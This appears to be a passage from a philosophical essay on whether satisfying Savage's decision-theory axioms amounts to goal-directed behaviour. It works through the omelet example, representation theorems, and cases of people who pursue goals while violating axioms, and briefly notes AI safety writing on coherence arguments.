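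The result therefore depends on what it means for states to be independent of acts. Bradley says in one place that Savage requires causal independence and in another that he requires probabilistic independence. The choice between them makes no difference in most decisions, but here they give opposite answers. Savage's book does not discuss Nozick's puzzle, which appeared fifteen years later. The causal reading fits his scheme better, because a state is supposed to describe the part of the world that is not up to the person, and whether the prediction comes true is partly up to them.

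## What the axioms say about having goals

Savage proved that anyone who satisfies his axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. But a person can choose as if they had a goal without having one, so the theorem does not by itself connect the axioms with Hansson's "goal-directed behaviour". There are three separate claims we could make about a person who satisfies the axioms:

- Their choices fit the formula for expected utility.
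- They have beliefs and desires of the strengths that appear in the formula.
- Those beliefs and desires cause their choices.

Savage's theorem shows only that choices satisfying the axioms fit some probabilities and utilities. Suppose a cook's preferences fit a probability of 0.9 that the sixth egg is good and the utilities in the omelet example, so he uses the saucer. He may never have formed a view about the egg. Or he may be about 90 percent sure the egg is good and want a good omelet, but use the saucer only because his mother always did. In ordinary speech, he acts with a goal if he wants an omelet, thinks the saucer will help him get one, and uses it for that reason.

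### Two ways to read the numbers

On the as-if reading, probabilities and utilities only summarise a person's preferences. Thoma calls this view constructivist and notes that Savage presented his theory this way. Someone who violates the axioms then has no probabilities or utilities, and someone who satisfies them automatically maximises expected utility. Telling people to maximise expected utility therefore means telling them to satisfy the axioms.

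On the realist reading, a utility measures how strongly a person wants something, and a probability measures how confident they are. People have these states of mind whether or not their preferences satisfy the axioms, so they can fail to choose the act with the highest expected utility. If they can tell by introspection how strong their beliefs and desires are, they can work out which act that is without ranking hundreds of imaginary acts.

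The difference matters when someone gives in to temptation. Suppose a dieter eats a cake he had decided not to eat. A realist can say that he wanted to lose weight more than he wanted the cake, and acted against his own goal. On the as-if reading, the cake had more utility for him at that moment. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that utility then becomes "the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and includes the impulses that get in the way of what we want.

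Jeffrey suggested that the dieter prefers the cake but would also prefer not to have that preference. Meacham and Weisberg answer that on this account he has done nothing we could criticise, since he maximised expected utility and merely has an unfulfilled wish about his own tastes. This seems right, because part of having a goal is being able to fail at it through one's own fault, and the as-if reading doesn't allow for such failure.

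### Other minds behind the same choices

A realist has to explain why the numbers in the theorem describe what is in the person's mind. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we could represent a cash machine as a human bank teller who never tires, but this would not make it one.

They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility and wants to keep Irene Adler safe. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but leaves his preferences among acts unchanged. Holmes now wants Adler to be in danger and knows what would put her there, yet he still acts to protect her. His preferences still satisfy the axioms, so Savage's method gives him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, although these no longer match his beliefs and desires. To rule out such a mind, we would need the psychological claim that desires affect preferences, which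 does not follow from Savage's theorem.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a different problem in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000). Savage showed that only one probability fits a person's preferences if the person maximises expected utility. If we allow other rules for combining beliefs with desires, numbers that are not probabilities fit the same preferences. Meacham and Weisberg give an example in which an event with probability *p* gets the number

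*b* = 1/(1 − *p*) − 2.

| Probability *p* | Alternative number *b* |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8 |
| 1 | infinite |

These numbers break every law of probability, since some are negative, they have no upper limit, and they do not add as probabilities do. But *b* rises whenever *p* does, so a person who always bets on the event with the higher *b* makes the same bets as before. To rank other acts, this person can multiply each utility by (*b* + 1)/(*b* + 2). If the egg is good with *b* = 8 and rotten with *b* = −0.89, these weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the saucer is worth 93 as usual. No one could tell from the person's choices whether they have probabilities and maximise expected utility, or have these numbers and follow this other rule.

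Zynda concludes that only what all such representations share is real. It can be a fact that you think rain more likely than snow, but the number attached to rain comes from how we choose to describe you. Meacham and Weisberg think more is real than that. You can decide without thinking whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on a politician being an alien, but you need longer to decide which of two politicians is more likely to be an alien. The natural explanation is that your confidence differs greatly in the first case and only slightly in the second.

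In Savage's theory, Zynda's view leaves more facts about belief in place than has been suggested. You consider rain twice as likely as snow if you could split rain into two events that each seem as likely to you as snow. This is a fact about how you order events, so every representation shares it. We can also compare two people who both believe a coin is fair by asking how many sequences of tosses each considers as likely as rain. Much of the difference between *p* and *b* therefore looks like the difference between two temperature scales.

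Mr Smith's case is harder for a realist. The two husbands make the same bets, but only the second thinks his wife is more likely to live than to die, so their beliefs differ in how they rank the two outcomes, as well as in scale.

### Inference to the best explanation

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reply to these arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*. They accept that a person's preferences could satisfy the axioms and still be disconnected from their beliefs and desires. But they suggest that the best explanation of preferences that satisfy the axioms is that the probabilities and utilities in the formula describe the beliefs and desires behind them.

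This reply has some force, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if someone ranked thousands of acts exactly as a certain set of beliefs and desires would require, yet had no such beliefs or desires. But consistency can have other explanations. A cash machine is consistent because its designers wanted it to be, and Holmes is consistent because of what he used to want. We also can't use the reply to work out which husband Mr Smith is, since both explanations appeal to beliefs and desires and fit his bets perfectly.

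Another difficulty is that real people do not satisfy the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg argue that other theories predict their choices better, such as cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and give distorted weights to probabilities. An inference to the best explanation would therefore favour those theories for actual people. We could restrict the inference to people who do satisfy the axioms, but nobody has studied any. Meacham and Weisberg compare making a claim about such people to claiming that perfectly impartial people would have no bodily desires, which we have no evidence for or against.

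Thoma suggests looking for separate reasons to think that people with beliefs and desires should maximise expected utility. She describes an argument from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that if utility covers everything you care about, your best estimate of how much utility an act will bring should guide you. He uses results of de Finetti's to argue that this estimate is the act's expected utility. Buchak would answer that a reasonable person may care about the worst case as well as the best estimate.

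Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also starts with probabilities and utilities instead of deriving them from preferences. He takes dominance as the most basic requirement on preference and uses it to justify a version of expected utility. Arguments like these can support the expected utility formula as a rule for realists, but they do not show that a person whose choices fit the formula is following it.

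### Preferences as choices or as states of mind

The same disagreement arises about preference itself. Behaviourists hold that the terms "preference", "belief" and "desire" in a theory of choice only redescribe what people do, while mentalists hold that they refer to something in the mind that explains it. Dietrich and List (2012) defend mentalism in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* by comparing mental states with electrons, which also cannot be observed directly but which physicists treat as real.

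According to Thoma, philosophers usually reject the simplest behaviourist view, that you prefer whatever you actually chose. On that view a preference cannot explain a choice, and nobody can choose against their preferences. Savage's own test is what a person would choose between two acts, so it describes a disposition, which can exist before anyone makes the offer. The dispute over behaviourism is also not clear-cut. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues against Dietrich and List that if we identify mental states by the roles they play, claims about them reduce to claims about how people respond to inputs.

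Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, thinks mentalism is better for describing how people choose, but that we need the behaviourist reading when we use the theory to say how they should choose. Meacham and Weisberg seem to hold the opposite, because if the theorem defines your utilities, you maximise their expectation automatically, and the advice to do so is empty.

The advice has content if it means "satisfy the axioms", since people often fail to do that. Meacham and Weisberg answer that the theorem is then irrelevant, because we had to accept the axioms before we could use it. They are right that the theorem gives no new reason to accept the axioms. But it is useful to someone who already accepts them, because it lets them calculate complicated preferences from a few simple ones. Savage wanted to use his theory this way, which requires no view about what causes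 choices.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Setting aside these doubts about the mind, we can ask whether fitting the formula is enough to make behaviour goal-directed. P5 requires the person to prefer some consequence to another, but a simple construction makes any behaviour fit the formula.

Suppose a man always breaks the sixth egg into the bowl, whatever he has heard about the egg. We assign utility 1 to his having used the bowl and 0 to his having done anything else.

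| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Break it into a saucer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Throw it away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

He maximises expected utility at every probability. The same would be true if he threw the egg at the wall. If his behaviour is more complicated, we can assign utility 1 to whatever he actually does at each moment. In this sense, even a falling stone maximises expected utility if we assign utility 1 to falling.

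This construction depends on letting consequences mention the act. Bradley (2015) explains in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that, for Savage, the value of a consequence must not depend on the act that produced it or the state in which it occurs, so two acts can differ in value only through their consequences. If the consequences in our example describe only breakfast, the man's habit can conflict with his other choices.

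For instance, suppose we tell him that the sixth egg is rotten. He still uses the bowl, and so gets no omelet and five ruined eggs when he could have had a five-egg omelet. By P3, he must then prefer the ruined eggs to the omelet in general, so if someone else is cooking and offers him either one, he should take the ruined eggs. If he takes the omelet, as he surely would, he violates P3, because a five-egg omelet must have the same place in his ranking in both decisions.

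We can make his choices fit the axioms by describing the consequences more finely. "A five-egg omelet, after throwing an egg away" is then different from "a five-egg omelet that somebody else cooked", so he can dislike the first and like the second. If we describe every consequence like this, none appears in two decisions, so no two of his choices can conflict. We can even invent a ranking of all the imaginary acts for him that satisfies all seven axioms. But we can't use the ranking to predict what he will do next, since we had to watch him choose before we could write it down.

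Savage's theory also includes acts that make no sense. One of them gives "no omelet, after using the bowl" in one state and "a five-egg omelet, after throwing an egg away" in another, so the cook would have to choose between the bowl and the bin based on a fact he does not know.

### How finely to describe consequences

We cannot solve the problem by excluding acts from consequences altogether, because people sometimes care about what they do as well as what comes of it. A pacifist may refuse to fire a gun even if someone else will fire it instead. Savage's definition of a consequence is broad enough to include having fired the gun oneself.

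Philosophers have therefore proposed limits on which distinctions count, and Thoma compares three of them. Broome's rule from the Allais problem allows a distinction only if it would not be irrational to prefer one outcome to the other. Philip Pettit allows a distinction only if the outcomes differ in some quality the person cares about, and he does not define caring in terms of preferences. James Dreier allows one whenever the person actually prefers one outcome to the other in some circumstances.

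The man with the bowl fares differently under these rules. He seems to pass Dreier's, because his choices already show a preference for outcomes that involve the bowl. He fails Broome's if it is irrational to want to use a bowl for its own sake. Under Pettit's, the result depends on whether he cares about using it. If he does, perhaps because it belonged to his grandmother, he seems to have a strange goal and to pursue it well. If he is only acting from habit, he has no such goal.

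Savage's axioms can therefore separate goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour only if we add a view of what the person cares about or what it is reasonable to care about. Pettit's rule fits the question best, but to apply it we need to know something about the person's goals before we look at the axioms.

AI safety researchers have debated the same question. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018), assigned utility 1 to the history of the world that an AI system's behaviour produces and 0 to every other history. Every system maximises a utility function of this kind, so he concluded that maximising expected utility does not imply pursuing goals. Elliott Thornley, in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), challenged the claim that a system must maximise expected utility to avoid choices that are bad by its own standards. A system with incomplete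 preferences can avoid such choices by following the same policy that protects the person with the two holidays.

### People with goals who break an axiom

Satisfying the axioms might be necessary for having a goal, even if it is not sufficient. We can test this by looking for people who clearly pursue goals but break an axiom.

Thoma takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man must choose between caring for his sick mother and joining the French Resistance. He neither prefers one course nor is indifferent between them, because he cannot weigh his duty to his mother against a just cause. If he lacks a preference in this sense, he violates the completeness part of P1. He still has goals, and the choice is hard because he has two. He may spend weeks finding out who else could look after his mother and how to join the fighters.

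Whether the young man violates P1 depends on what we mean by a preference. If a preference is a disposition to choose, his ranking could be complete, because there may be a fact about which course he would take if he had to decide now. But then we would be attributing to him a verdict he has not reached. Some decision theorists require only that a person could fill in the missing preferences without breaking the other axioms. He could do that in several ways, so he meets this weaker requirement.

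P2 excludes people who care about the spread of outcomes. Suppose a gardener wants tomatoes and values each extra one equally. One bed yields 4 tomatoes in any weather. Another yields 10 in a sunny summer and none otherwise, and she thinks a sunny summer has probability 1/2. The second bed has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. But if she follows Buchak's formula with *r*(*p*) = *p*², the second bed's value is only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so she plants the first.

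That one choice breaks no axiom, because we could explain it by supposing that each extra tomato matters less to her than the last. But if she applies the same formula everywhere, she will make choices like Allais's that no assignment of utilities can explain. She still chooses, waters and weeds for the sake of tomatoes, and she never plants a bed that does worse than another in some weather and no better in any. Maximizing expected utility is therefore only one way to pursue tomatoes under uncertainty.

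The third example is someone with an absolute priority. Molnar (2017), in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, describes an economist who accepts the other six axioms but would not bet their life against a penny at any odds. This person compares options by the chance of death first and considers money only to break a tie.

| Act | Chance of death | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
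| Leave the penny | 0 | nothing |
| Take the penny | one in a trillion | almost 1 cent |

A person who would refuse a penny if taking it carried any chance of death, however small, violates P6. Under P6, some small enough chance of death would be worth accepting for a penny.

Almost everything people do slightly changes their risk of dying, so someone who always put survival first would hardly ever choose on the basis of money or comfort. That may be a good reason to think the priority unreasonable, but it is no reason to deny that they have a goal, since hardly anyone pursues a single goal so relentlessly.

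People can also have goals and violate the axioms by accident. Meacham and Weisberg mention shoppers who will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. It is more natural to say that these shoppers want to save money and do it imperfectly than that they especially value large percentage discounts.

### Goals and rationality

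Having a goal is different from being rational. In *Rationality of Belief* (2012), Gilboa, Schmeidler and the economist Andrew Postlewaite argue that satisfying the axioms is neither sufficient nor necessary for rationality. The axioms do not rule out unreasonable beliefs, so a cook who is almost certain that every egg laid on a Tuesday is rotten can satisfy all seven. People also often lack the information to form a single probability, and admitting this can then be more rational than inventing one, even though it violates the axioms.

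The cook with the odd belief about Tuesdays throws away eggs to get a good omelet, so his behaviour is goal-directed even though it is foolish. He is no counterexample to the idea that people who satisfy the axioms have goals. But the point about missing information does count against the idea that people with goals must satisfy the axioms. Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices is trying to win $100 in both, but has no single probability for a black ball.

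Savage would have accepted the complaint that the axioms are too weak, since he wanted only a test of consistency. The complaint that they are too strong is more serious, because it concerns people who have thought carefully and still do not want to satisfy them.

### Options, choice and a standard of value

Hansson's definition involves options, non-random choice and a standard for comparing outcomes. Savage's scheme makes some of this precise and leaves other parts out.

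Savage's theory defines acts exactly but does not explain where options come from. Hansson regards this as a general failing of decision theory. He cites a study by Henry Mintzberg and colleagues of 25 decision processes, in 21 of which the phase of finding or designing possible solutions dominated the others. Decision theorists study almost only the final comparison. Hansson defends this emphasis in part, because the comparison makes the process a decision, but he thinks this does not excuse neglecting the other phases. Coming up with a new way to reach a goal is often the clearest sign that someone has one. A cook who finds no eggs in the house and borrows some from a neighbour shows more about what he wants than one who picks from a list of given options.

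The axioms describe non-random choice in much more detail than Hansson's phrase does. A man who always takes whichever act we mention first chooses in a completely regular way, but whether he picks the saucer or the bowl depends on which we mention first, even if we add a small bonus to the other act. No ranking fits his choices, so they violate P1. The axioms require a person's choices to fit together across different decisions, which seems close to what we mean by choosing for the sake of something.

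Utility gives a precise standard of value, even for trade-offs and risks that most goals leave vague. But Savage's theory treats each act as a complete plan, so it does not describe how a person makes the plan or returns to the goal when something goes wrong.

The axioms also don't require goals to last, because they apply to a person's preferences at a single time. Suppose a man sets out at eight o'clock to buy eggs for an omelet. At five past he would rather have a newspaper, and at ten past he would rather be in bed. He turns around each time and ends the morning with nothing. His preferences at each moment could satisfy all seven axioms. We might say that he had three goals in ten minutes, but someone who did this all his life would hardly seem to be pursuing anything.

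The scheme also doesn't cover where goals come from. Bradley notes that people often take their standards from projects and responsibilities they already have. The source of a goal can affect what a person does later. Two generals may rank all the outcomes of a battle in the same way, though one wants to win because his government ordered him to and the other because he wants revenge. If the government withdraws the order, the first will stop and the second will want to go on. Savage could include the withdrawal in a larger table and give the two men different utilities there, but the table would record the difference between them without explaining it.
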